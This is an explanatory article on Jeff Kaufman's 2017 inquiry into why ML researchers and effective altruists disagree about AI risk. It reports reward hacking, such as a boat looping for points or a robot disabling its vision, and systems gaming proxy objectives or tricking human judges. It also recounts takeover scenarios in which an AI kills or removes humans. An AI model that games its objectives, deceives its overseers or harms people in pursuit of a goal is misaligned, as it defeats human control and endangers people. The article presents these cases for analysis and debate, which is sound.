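# Jeff Kaufman's 2017 Superintelligence Risk Project

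## What did Jeff Kaufman set out to find out in 2017, and how did he go about it?

In the summer of 2017, the American programmer Jeff Kaufman spent about three weeks on the Superintelligence Risk Project, an informal inquiry whose notes he posted on his blog. He wanted to understand why two groups of people he respected disagreed sharply about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Many people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, had come to rank those dangers above every other problem. His friends in machine learning (ML), the field that builds computer systems that learn a task from data or feedback instead of following hand-written rules, saw nothing worth working on yet.

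Kaufman was close to both groups. He began giving away half of his income in 2009, according to *Listen*, a feature from his old college, Swarthmore. He worked at Google largely because of how much the salary let him donate. He then took a job at Wave for about half the pay to help build a mobile money system for East Africa, as he explained in *Leaving Google, Joining Wave*. Wave laid him off on 19 June 2017. The next day, in *What's Next?* (2017), he went through his options, which included moving into AI through an engineering job or a PhD. He wrote that many people he respected now thought AI risk was the best place for EA effort, and that he was "less convinced" but ought to learn more.

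On 26 June, Kaufman described a puzzling disagreement in *Looking into AI Risk* (2017). 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, ranked AI risk first on its list of global issues, which it judged by scale, neglectedness and solvability. But Kaufman had many friends in machine learning, and he reported that "none of them think AI risk is worth working on now." He found such a large disagreement strange and somewhat worrying.

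If Kaufman finished the inquiry still thinking AI risk was a poor field to work in, he might persuade others not to enter it, which would matter because 80,000 Hours and other EAs were steering many people there. If he changed his mind, he might persuade some of his ML friends too, and there was a fair chance that some of the work would suit his own skills. He also recognized that he might never reach a firm answer, or might convince only himself.

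### Background to the disagreement

Kaufman used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean machines as smart as humans. Superintelligence is AI that is smarter than humans. In an early definition from 1964, the mathematician I. J. Good described it as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work (cited in Kaufman, 2026, *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

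That would be dangerous, according to the usual argument, because people find it hard to specify what they care about. Kaufman's closing post, *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion* (2017), includes a version of this argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Kaufman also illustrates the problem with a game in which one player names a goal and the other shows how single-minded pursuit of it leads to a world nobody wanted.

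By 2017 researchers were trying to deal with this in two different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, worked on the theory of how an AI should reason and make decisions, under the names "highly reliable agent design" and "agent foundations". One topic was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Kaufman thought the best summary of the case for this work came from Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy. In Dewey's account, people may be unable to intervene once an AI system becomes capable enough, and even a minor mistake in its design could be catastrophic. Designers who lack a satisfying description of good reasoning will make many mistakes, so they should start by developing a fundamental understanding of it. The argument does not depend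 on any particular way for an AI to fail, because the work is meant to guard against failures that nobody has thought of.

The other approach was to study safety in ordinary machine learning systems. Its best-known statement was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by Dario Amodei and others that the *Timeline of AI safety* lists as a landmark of 2016. One of its problems is safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing damage. A cleaning robot, for instance, should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Researchers can build such a system and test whether a proposed fix works.

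Shortly before Kaufman began, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) published *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey that was the best evidence at the time of what the wider field expected. The survey, conducted in 2016, drew 352 responses from researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years. They expected machines to translate languages as well as people by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and work as surgeons by 2053. Katja Grace later noted on the AI Impacts blog that the paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

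The answers were not very consistent. Respondents expected the automation of all human jobs to take 120 years, some 75 years longer than AI that beats humans at every task, although the two sound much alike. On his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander pointed out that the researchers rated AI research as the hardest occupation to automate, at about 80 years, yet put the automation of all jobs some forty years after that. He suspected that the wording of the questions had shaped the answers. The main estimate was still stable across surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a second survey, in late 2019, again found a 50% likelihood of human-level machine intelligence by about 2060.

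Since these forecasts, AI experts have again expected slower progress than happened, according to Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored predictions against the previous 18 months. The survey also bore on Kaufman's puzzle about why his friends stayed away from the problem. If ML researchers as a group gave even odds of human-level AI within most of their lifetimes, a belief that it would never come could hardly be the reason. But the survey's median dates could not show what the reason was.

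### The argument he brought with him

Kaufman already had a view on the subject when he began the project. In August 2015 he gave a talk at the EA Global conference and posted the text as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). He had expected to sit on a panel and learned only two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk. The text is rough, as he admitted, but its argument about AI is clear.

The argument depends on feedback loops. Someone who buys a bad product for himself can complain or go to another shop. A donor buys things for other people and may never learn that they were useless, so charities need a way to find out. This is feasible for poverty work, where researchers can run experiments and the charity evaluator GiveWell could very roughly estimate that bednets against malaria cost $2,300 per life saved. Kaufman granted that AI risk was far more neglected, which normally counts in a cause's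 favour, but he saw no way to tell whether the work was helping. People might reason that a safe AI needs certain properties and that certain theorems would help to secure them, and then prove those theorems. If the first step was wrong, nobody would find out, because "everything will still seem like it's going well" and mathematicians might even admire the results.

A user of LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and AI, replied to this 2015 talk in *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*, which was online by mid-February 2016, more than a year before the 2017 project. The critic split Kaufman's question in two. The first part was whether people can observe the effect of their work on existential risk and correct course, and the critic answered that they can't in the ordinary experimental sense. The second was whether people can have justified confidence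 in that work without observing its effect. The critic argued that they sometimes can, because careful reasoning also leads to true beliefs. For example, the founders of the Against Malaria Foundation had to choose bednets before they had seen their own programme work.

The critic also told a story about stakes, in which a driver on an empty road sees a man with a flat tyre and, further on, someone lying motionless. The driver knows how to change a tyre but has no medical training. Few people would conclude that the driver should change the tyre first.

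This is a fair answer to anyone who would rule out a cause merely because its results are hard to see, but it is a weaker answer to Kaufman's actual worry. The malaria charity's founders started on a guess, but once the nets were up they could count malaria cases and change their plans. The driver who walks over to the person on the ground also learns something on arrival. A mathematician who has picked an irrelevant theorem gets no such correction. The critic partly conceded this at the end of the reply, saying that if nobody knows how to judge work on existential risk, finding out how may be the most valuable thing to do.

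Kaufman had also aimed his argument at mathematical work like MIRI's, and *Concrete Problems* appeared the following year. Experiments on working systems do give feedback, at least about those systems. Whether the lessons carry over to a much more capable AI became one of the main questions in his interviews. Kaufman later wrote, in *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022), that the lack of good feedback loops had long been his main reason for scepticism about work on existential risk, but that in several major areas it now seemed practical to tell whether the work was going well.

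### Reading, talking and writing up

On 26 June, Kaufman planned to read for background, talk to a lot of people and write things up, all within a few days. His reading list began with an 80,000 Hours article and included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Concrete Problems, and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* calls Bostrom's book the most detailed argument for a particular risk from AI. Kaufman soon added Holden Karnofsky's case for making AI risk a priority at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky saw "much room for debate" about the decision but judged the gamble well worth taking.

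Kaufman noticed that every author on his original reading list wanted AI risk prioritised except the last, Maciej Ceglowski, who had mocked the idea in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He asked his readers for pieces in which ML experts explained why they did not think AI risk a high priority, "if they exist", and later added a critical response to Bostrom by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. His reading still mostly made the case for concern, so he would have to get most of the case against it by talking to people.

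A week later he decided to turn it into a larger project. In the kickoff post of 3 July, *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017), he said he expected to spend about a month on it and had applied for an EA Grant. He had read about two thirds of the pieces on the list, which made up nearly all of its word count because Bostrom's book is so long. He had talked to one person from each camp. He published five guesses about where the disagreement might lie, so that readers could see which ones he kept or dropped.

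By 10 July, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), Kaufman had discarded some of his hypotheses. For example, he had wondered whether ML researchers would take the risk seriously as AGI came closer, but he now thought this was not a real source of disagreement, because those who believed AGI was close generally did take it seriously. He did much of the testing in the comments, where Christiano, Amodei and Yudkowsky replied. In his next update, he pointed readers to the replies he thought most useful and reported that another hypothesis, about how far off each side thought AGI was, had turned out wrong.

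Kaufman published that next update, *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), on 18 July, at the start of his third week. He wrote that he was "hitting diminishing returns" and was about to stop. He had withdrawn his grant application after reaching the phone interview. The Centre for Effective Altruism was reviewing more than 700 applications for that round, according to the EA Newsletter (2017). He also disliked the work, which was solitary apart from long talks with a housemate and called for a kind of thinking he enjoyed only in moderation. By 17 August he had decided to go back to Google.

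Kaufman did not publish his conclusion until 15 September. He blamed the delay on job applications, house projects and a wait for one last set of conversation notes, which were never published. He let interviewees choose no write-up, an anonymous one or one under their own name, and they could change their minds at any time, even after he had prepared a draft. In this case, he and the interviewee revised his draft at length until it matched the interviewee's views, and the interviewee then decided against publishing it in any form.

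The rule probably made his conversations franker, particularly with researchers who might not want their names on an opinion about a contentious subject, but it also left few public records of them. Kaufman's conclusion thanks fifteen people by name and "several others" who spoke to him anonymously, yet only three write-ups of conversations are known, including those with the computer science professors Michael Littman and Bryce Wiedenbeck. The number of interviews is also uncertain, because the fifteen include the housemate and Kaufman thanked them for help in general.

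Readers can therefore check Kaufman's account of those three conversations and of the comments, but for the rest they have only his summary. When he wrote on 10 July that he thought "most ML researchers" considered AGI too far away for useful work, he was giving an impression from a few conversations with people he could reach and who were willing to talk. At least half of the fifteen named people worked on AI safety or for organisations that studied or funded it, so the published names lean the same way as the reading list. The sceptics' side of the argument depends more heavily on Kaufman's paraphrase, and nobody can tell whether the withdrawn notes would have strengthened it.

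## What did the researchers tell him, and where did they disagree?

Kaufman published notes on conversations with four researchers: Dario Amodei, Michael Littman, Bryce Wiedenbeck and an anonymous researcher at a large industry laboratory. The notes are listed in *Posts :: airisk*, his index of posts on AI risk. The three named researchers all thought AGI was possible but disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on its safety in 2017.

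### Amodei's case for starting now

Amodei was a lead author of Concrete Problems and a research scientist at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory with about 55 staff. Kaufman sought him out because Amodei was an ML researcher who worried about AI risk.

In *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, published on 4 July 2017, Amodei divides intelligence into three abilities: predicting the environment, acting on those predictions, and having and carrying out complex goals. Researchers had put most of their effort into prediction and action, because many hard problems have very simple goals, such as winning at Go or recognising handwriting. For other tasks, people can recognise a good result but cannot write it down as a reward function, the formula that scores a system's behaviour.

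In 2017, the difficulty of specifying goals mostly limited what people could do with machine learning. Amodei worried that progress on prediction and action would get far ahead of progress on goals. If people still had little practice at specifying complex goals when AGI arrived, they might get those goals wrong. He wanted researchers to start working on goals right away so that this part of the field could keep up.

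Later that month, Wiblin (2017) published an interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, in which Amodei gave an example from a boat-racing game. The aim was to finish the race quickly, but the game awarded points for hitting targets along the way. One small lagoon was full of targets, so a boat could get the most points by looping around in it and never finishing.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called this "reward hacking". In its example, an imaginary cleaning robot might disable its own vision if its reward depended on seeing no mess. The robot might also knock over a vase because that was the fastest way across the room. It would have to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, without asking a person each time, and to recognise that habits from an office could be dangerous in a factory. Simple remedies often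 fail. For example, if the designers penalised every change to the room, the robot would try to stop other people from changing it too.

Amodei and his co-authors avoided relying on superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative. Amodei told Kaufman that safety work should be worth doing as ordinary ML research, even for someone who did not care about the long term. Kaufman noted that this would ground the work and give it the feedback he had found missing in 2015. In the interview with Wiblin, Amodei added that nobody can do research on AGI itself because nobody can build one, so researchers should look for a conceptually similar present-day problem that they can test.

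Kaufman wondered why altruists were needed for this, since companies also want their systems to do what they are told. Amodei gave two reasons. Work on safety and on transparency (understanding how a system reaches its answers) is difficult and more useful in the long run than in the short run, so companies will tend to do too little of it. There were also many more promising research directions than researchers, so which ones got explored depended heavily on individual researchers' interests.

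Amodei thought the work mattered more the sooner AGI might come. If AGI needed many new breakthroughs, research on goals would probably have time to catch up, but the risk was much higher if it needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling.

### Learning a goal from comparisons

Amodei's main example of useful work was *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), a paper that he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had just released. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives rewards and gradually shifts towards whatever earns more. A programmer normally writes the reward function, but the system in this paper had to work it out from people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

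The method uses two neural networks. The policy chooses actions, and the reward predictor estimates how good a person would think them. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or says that they cannot be compared.
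3. The software adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

Fitting the predictor requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the predicted rewards added up over the first and second clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is:

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it is about 95%. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Training adjusts the predictor to give a higher probability to the choices people made. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

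Kaufman was interested in how the system could request help only where it was most uncertain. The researchers usually trained three reward predictors on different samples of the comparisons, then asked people about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. These differences were a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

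With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning using the true reward function on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The system beat the standard method at Enduro, a driving game, but could not get past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. It also learned things for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

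In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. The system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The predictor had captured only part of the goal, so the policy could get high predicted rewards without scoring. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system learns.

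The paper is good evidence for Amodei's claim that research on goals can also be good machine learning. It is much weaker evidence about AGI, because people could easily judge a backflip but might not be able to judge the work of a system smarter than they are. Amodei told Wiblin that the paper made a little progress on one safety problem, and that future systems might try to trick the people judging them. Some of his colleagues had replied that it was machine learning work and that they did not see the connection to AGI.

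Amodei accepted that they might be right. If the final systems turned out to be too different, he would simply have done some other kind of ML research, and people would work on safety later. That is a good reason for an ML researcher to choose this topic over another, but it is less persuasive for someone in Kaufman's position, who was comparing AI safety with malaria nets and needed to know whether the work would do more good than ordinary technical research.

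### "We just don't know what AGI would look like"

Littman, who taught at Brown University, did not think work on long-term AI risk was valuable. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (9 July 2017), he expected people to build AGI eventually but thought it was very far off, mainly in the technical and conceptual work remaining, but also in time. He thought so many breakthroughs were still to come that nobody could do productive work on superintelligence risk yet.

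Working with deep learning (neural networks with many layers) had made Littman less impressed by it. When he tried to replicate published results, he often found that they depended on several settings being in just the right range. Amodei had noticed a similar weakness. He told Wiblin that a speech recogniser could learn from 10,000 hours of American speech and then do terribly with a British or Indian accent. Littman took this brittleness as a sign that the field still lacked important ideas, while Amodei saw it as a safety problem that researchers could start to fix.

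Littman and Amodei were closer to agreeing about theoretical work. Littman worried that people concerned about AI risk were making deductions that were consistent with each other but untested in the world. He said that since nobody could tell whether this was progress, it probably wasn't. He gave MIRI as an example but did not mean to single it out. Amodei was also suspicious of research without an empirical feedback loop, because he thought people easily fool themselves.

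*Concrete Problems* met that standard, so Littman objected to it on different grounds. He had only skimmed the paper, but he thought that getting better at specifying what people care about was a great research problem. He was working on it himself, and Christiano and colleagues cite a 2017 paper he co-wrote on learning from human feedback. But he did not think such work would help with long-term safety, because nobody knew anything yet about what AGI would look like.

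In a follow-up email, Littman explained why he distrusted predictions that more computing power would lead to AGI. Physicists can successfully extrapolate from what they know to distant galaxies, or to what happens when a lot of energy is concentrated in one place. He thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a physical quantity that could be extrapolated in the same way. He said that people easily misread their own introspection, and that the science of how minds produce new ideas was still very young.

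This is a strong objection to anyone who was confident that scaling would be enough, but Amodei's argument required only a reasonable chance that it would be. He told Wiblin that things might well turn out fine, perhaps with more than 50% probability, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. Littman's email gives reasons to doubt the extrapolation, but it does not show that the chance was small enough to ignore.

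Kaufman tried to find out whether this was the real disagreement. He asked Littman about "prosaic AGI", a term he had heard from Paul Christiano for AGI built with current techniques, without learning anything new about how intelligence works. Littman did not think it was possible. Kaufman then asked what people should work on if it were. Littman struggled to imagine this because it was so far from what he believed. He thought he probably still wouldn't put loss of control among the most urgent problems, but he was very unsure. If Littman had said he would switch to safety research, that would have been good evidence that prosaic AGI was the crux, but his actual answer was weak evidence that it wasn't.

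Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore, agreed with Littman that AGI was possible and could be a serious problem, but that nobody could work on it productively yet. He looked at *Concrete Problems* and the human preferences paper before the interview. He thought both were good ML research but very unlikely to make AGI safer (*Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck*, 14 July 2017).

One of his reasons concerned utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much someone wants it. Economists use them because they make the mathematics manageable, but Wiedenbeck thought they described real human behaviour badly. He saw much of the research on learning from humans as an attempt to learn such functions. This approach could solve some problems well, but he thought it very unlikely to lead to AGI.

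The criticism fits the human preferences paper fairly well. Its reward predictor assigns a number to each moment of behaviour and treats people's choices as a noisy reflection of the totals. But the researchers used these numbers to guide a system's behaviour, and a rough model of human preferences may be good enough for that. Wiedenbeck's objection is strongest if AGI has no reward function, because a better way of learning one would then be of little use.

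Kaufman asked Wiedenbeck why AGI should look so different from current systems, but they "couldn't make progress there". Wiedenbeck believed there were deep questions about intelligence that nobody yet understood, and that answering them would lead to very different kinds of ML. He thought deep learning might still be used to solve specific problems within a larger system. Like Littman, he was relying on a judgement about how much the field did not know, and neither could argue for that judgement in a way that would persuade someone who did not share it.

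### Would neglected research catch up by itself?

The anonymous researcher doubted the value of early safety work for a different reason. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (20 July 2017), they argued that hardware and data almost entirely determine how fast ML advances. They thought that researchers in the mid-1950s, given the hardware and data of 2017, would have reached roughly the same point within ten or twenty years. For example, people knew how to train neural networks with several layers decades before they had enough computing power to make them useful.

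The researcher took a similar view of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go. Many people saw it as a sudden leap because a problem that had seemed ten years away was solved in about two. The researcher thought it would have taken nearly ten years on academic budgets, but a company had seen promising early results and put far more engineers and hardware into the problem than anyone had before.

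If this is right, there is little point in trying to influence the field more than a few years ahead. As hardware improved, easy problems would accumulate in a neglected area, researchers would notice them, and the area would quickly catch up. Amodei's plan to help research on goals keep pace would then make little difference.

Kaufman thought the disagreement was largely about what fraction of the best research directions people pursue. If they pursue most of them, a neglected area will soon attract attention, but if they pursue only a few, as Amodei believed, it could stay neglected for a long time. AlphaGo shows that a company will invest heavily once a goal is within reach and success is easy to measure, but this does not settle the disagreement, because Amodei was worried about research whose benefits are harder to see.

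This researcher was a friend whom Kaufman knew from outside effective altruism, so he considered the interview closer to a random draw from the field than his others. One friend is still a very small sample. Littman thought that AGI required new ideas, while this researcher thought that ideas came fairly easily once the hardware was available. Both were sceptical about early safety work.

### From five questions to three cruxes

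Kaufman revised his account of the disagreement as he went along. In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, on 3 July, he had listed five questions that might explain it. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update*, he said what had become of each:

- **Are current approaches, with extensions and a lot of scaling, enough for AGI?** He kept this one, as a question about whether AGI will resemble current systems.
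- **Is it worth solving problems that are probably the wrong ones?** He left this open. He suspected that effective altruists were more willing to support work that would probably be useless but might be very valuable, at odds of around 15%.
- **How useful is a strong theoretical foundation?** This became a question about whether safety requires proof.
- **Is this like normal engineering, so that companies will solve it for their own reasons?** He dropped this after Amodei persuaded him that companies would underinvest.
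- **Will ML researchers take the risk seriously as AGI gets closer?** He dropped this one as well.

He also added the question of whether theoretical research can make progress without constant testing on real systems. Littman had pressed this point in the interview Kaufman published the day before.

By then Kaufman saw three camps. The "too soon" camp, which included Littman, held that AGI was too far away for anyone to know what it would be like. The "current systems" camp, which included Amodei, wanted to make existing ML systems safer and easier to understand. The "theory first" camp, associated mainly with MIRI, wanted theoretical foundations for provably safe AI.

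| Crux | Which camps it divides | How they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI look like current systems? | "Too soon" and "current systems" | The "current systems" camp thinks that it may, or that lessons will carry over anyway. The "too soon" camp thinks that nobody can know yet. |
| Does progress require application? | ML researchers and "theory first" | ML researchers want to keep testing ideas on real systems. The "theory first" camp is willing to apply its results much later. |
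| Does safety require proof? | "Theory first" and "current systems" | The "theory first" camp does not trust a system on observation alone. The "current systems" camp thinks that good enough evidence may do. |

In these cruxes, Wiedenbeck and Amodei differed over what anyone could do in 2017 about a badly designed AGI, not over whether it would be dangerous. Wiedenbeck thought it could be a serious problem, and Amodei thought it might well turn out fine.

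The table also makes the camps look more deliberate than they were. Kaufman reported in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) that many of the ML researchers he spoke to had not known anyone was trying to reduce superintelligence risk. Others associated the idea mainly with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI. One thought so poorly of Yudkowsky that they also thought poorly of everything connected with him, including effective altruism. Some of the resistance to safety work may therefore have been a reaction to the people best known for it, and some researchers had probably never considered an approach like Amodei's.

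### The technical distance hypothesis

On 11 July, Kaufman tried to reduce the disagreement among ML researchers to one main question. In *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017), he suggested that it might come down to how likely they thought it was that AGI would arrive soon and look a lot like current systems. He guessed that most of the people he had talked to would accept two statements:

- If there were a 10% chance of current systems leading to AGI within ten years, the questions in *Concrete Problems* would be very important for safety.
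- If the chance were less than 1%, they would still be interesting and useful research questions, but not important from an altruistic point of view.

On this account, Amodei and Littman could agree about what mattered and still reach opposite conclusions, because one put the chance above 10% and the other below 1%. Kaufman distinguished this question from the usual one of when AGI would arrive. A survey might give a date, but it would not show whether the system would resemble the systems of 2017. He also thought survey respondents gave fairly off-the-cuff answers.

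He had not yet checked the two statements with anyone. He planned to write back to the people he had interviewed and ask whether the statements captured their views, and what probability each of them gave and why.

A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II*, he said the hypothesis was incorrect. He did not explain why, but recommended comments by "Jacob, Paul, Dario", presumably Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano and Amodei, all of whom he later thanked for their help. Kaufman did not summarise those comments, and the archived copies of the post do not include them.

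He kept discussing distance to AGI, however. On 14 July, he had ended his notes on Wiedenbeck by saying that people's intuitions about it differed widely and that this was a common theme in his recent conversations. In the same update that rejected the hypothesis, he said his main takeaway from Wiedenbeck was that the technical distance was very high. Two days later, he connected the anonymous researcher's argument to distance too, saying that neglected research has more time to catch up if AGI is further away. In September, in *Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion*, he assessed the value of current safety work separately for people who thought human-level AI was near and those who thought it was far.

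These remarks can be consistent. Kaufman had rejected the claim that how far off AGI was made the *main* difference between researchers who thought they could work on the problem and those who thought they could not, but it could still be one of several differences. His description of the "current systems" camp included people who thought AGI was further off but expected what they learned now to carry over. Such a person might put the chance of AGI from current systems within ten years below 1% and still consider the research important, which the hypothesis did not allow for.

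Two of the published interviews also fit the hypothesis badly. Littman doubted that he would make loss of control a priority even if current techniques were enough for AGI. The anonymous researcher was sceptical largely because they thought neglected areas catch up without help, which is a view about how research works. But neither interview can show why Kaufman changed his mind, and he published none of the probabilities he had planned to collect.

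## Why did he find the examples of AI catastrophe unconvincing?

In conversations with Kaufman, people who doubted that superintelligence risk deserved priority often asked him for an example of what he meant, and he did not have a good one. On 13 July, in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), he wrote that he had never seen an example that made him think "yes, I see how that could happen", and that they all seemed "kind of silly" to him. He listed five and asked whether anyone had a better one.

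### The five examples

- The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, imagined an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi. It turns everything it can into computers and gets rid of humans, who might otherwise build nuclear bombs or a rival AI.
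- Jessica Taylor and three co-authors, in MIRI's research agenda for machine learning, imagined researchers asking a system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. One plan rents computers to search through possible remedies. Another spreads robotic laboratories that work fast but do great damage to the biosphere.
- 80,000 Hours imagined a drug company whose algorithms have the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. They design a drug that prevents cancer but releases a poison years later, once nearly everyone has taken it, because dead people do not get cancer.
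- The blogger Tim Urban told the story of Turry, a robot arm that a start-up is training to write marketing notes by hand. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour, against company rules. A month later it kills everyone, and it goes on to cover the Earth with stacks of notes.

Kaufman objected that a critic could easily respond to such examples by asking "but why would you" do that, or "but why wouldn't you just" do something else. Critics then became much less willing to engage. He found it very easy to come up with examples for other existential risks, and in his next update he named nuclear weapons and bioterrorism.

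Kaufman did not explain why each of the five examples is implausible, but it is easy to do. It is hard to see why anyone would tell a superintelligence to do nothing but calculate pi. The drug company would presumably check what else the molecule does. Researchers who saw the plan for robotic laboratories could reject it.

Some of these questions miss the purpose of the examples. Taylor and her co-authors were asking how to build systems that reliably produce the first kind of plan, not predicting that anyone would carry out the second. Kaufman was also fairly sure that nobody meant the paperclip story to be realistic. It illustrates two general claims that Yudkowsky later put to the economist Bryan Caplan. One is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI will not automatically be kind. The other is that an AI could harm people without hating them, because they are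 made of atoms it could use for something else. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first claim too full of jargon to judge, which suggests that stating the argument in general terms can also fail to persuade a sceptic.

The engineers in Urban's story have a believable reason to break the rule, since competitors are close behind them and an hour online seems harmless. But the passage Kaufman quoted does not explain how a handwriting robot could then learn to kill everyone on Earth within a day.

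The cancer drug example was meant to be a simplified picture of the real concern, so the objection weakens it more. Kaufman raised the example with someone called Owen, probably the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later told him that 80,000 Hours might replace it.

### Does the lack of a good story count against the risk?

Kaufman's complaint was that the examples were unpersuasive. He did not argue that this made the risk small, and it would not follow. A weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. Similarly, a writer describing how a superintelligence would defeat humanity can only give it plans that a human could think of, so the example may seem clumsy even if the danger is real.

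Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are also easier to picture because they have precedents, which has little to do with how likely they are. The United States used nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, and natural pandemics have killed millions of people. In 2017 nobody had seen an AI with general ability close to a human's. People would have struggled to tell a convincing story about superintelligence whether or not it was dangerous, so their failure to do so was only weak evidence that it wasn't dangerous.

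The lack of a convincing example was still some evidence. Bostrom's paperclip example dated from 2003, and if there were many easy routes to disaster, someone might have described one by 2017 that survived a sceptic's first question. The chess comparison explains why a writer can't say what a superintelligence would do, but it doesn't justify failing to explain why people would build it, give it a bad goal and let it act. Most of the "why would you" questions are about those human decisions, which writers can describe.

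### Two general statements instead of a story

In his update of 18 July, Kaufman recommended the comments by "Eliezer, Jim, Paul", presumably Yudkowsky, Jim Babcock and Christiano. Wei Dai had linked to the post on LessWrong three days earlier, in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk (by Jeff Kaufman)* (2017), where he pointed readers to Yudkowsky's reply and said he had written one too. The archived copies of Kaufman's post do not include these replies, and nobody else commented on Dai's link.

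*Superintelligence Risk Project: Conclusion* may include part of Christiano's answer. In it, Kaufman explained the problem by quoting one of Christiano's comments, but he did not say which post it came from. Christiano wrote that many things people care about are very hard to turn into precise objectives, because they are poorly defined or take a very long time to play out. People therefore use simple proxies, which a sophisticated agent can "game". He worried that important tasks would not get done well and that the world might become increasingly complex while being "driven by completely alien values".

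Suppose a government wants children to do well as adults. It cannot wait thirty years to find out whether they do, so it rewards a system for raising their test scores now. A weak system might do this by helping them learn, but a more capable one might find ways to raise scores that teach them nothing. In this case, the answer to "why wouldn't you just measure what you want?" is that nobody can measure it in time. The example doesn't require anyone to build something as strange as a paperclip maximiser, because governments and companies already rely on proxies.

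Kaufman took his other statement, about variables missing from an objective, from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). In an invented example, a system divides 100 units of a resource between *x* and *y*, so that *x* + *y* = 100, and its objective counts *x* but omits *y*. Each unit moved from *y* to *x* raises the system's score by one, so a system that maximizes its score will end at *x* = 100 and *y* = 0.

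Now suppose that people need both things, and that the real value of an outcome to them is *x* multiplied by *y*:

| Division of the 100 units | Score on the objective (*x*) | Value to people (*x* × *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 50, *y* = 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| *x* = 55, *y* = 45 | 55 | 2,475 |
| *x* = 100, *y* = 0 | 100 | 0 |

A weak optimiser that moves only five units does almost no harm, but one that can move all of them gets a perfect score while destroying everything people wanted. The problem could therefore grow as systems improve. Kaufman thought it was not yet a big problem because it was hard to get AI systems to do anything at all.

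Adding *y* to the objective works if *y* was the only thing missing. But if people also need a third thing, *z*, the system will divide the units between *x* and *y* and leave none for *z*. Kaufman's game of naming a goal and seeing how it goes wrong illustrates the same problem, and it lets a sceptic test any fix they like.

Russell wrote only that this would "often" happen. In the example, *y* falls to zero only because it competes with *x* for the same units. The argument also assumes a system that pursues a fixed objective very hard, and Wiedenbeck, for one, doubted that research on such systems would lead to AGI.

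Russell compared the problem to the stories of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." His statement and Christiano's are more convincing than Kaufman's five examples because they do not depend on one particular mistake. They explain why a system might do something harmful, but the sceptics had asked for more. Someone still had to describe a sequence of events in which people failed to notice the problem and switch the system off, and the harm became a global catastrophe.

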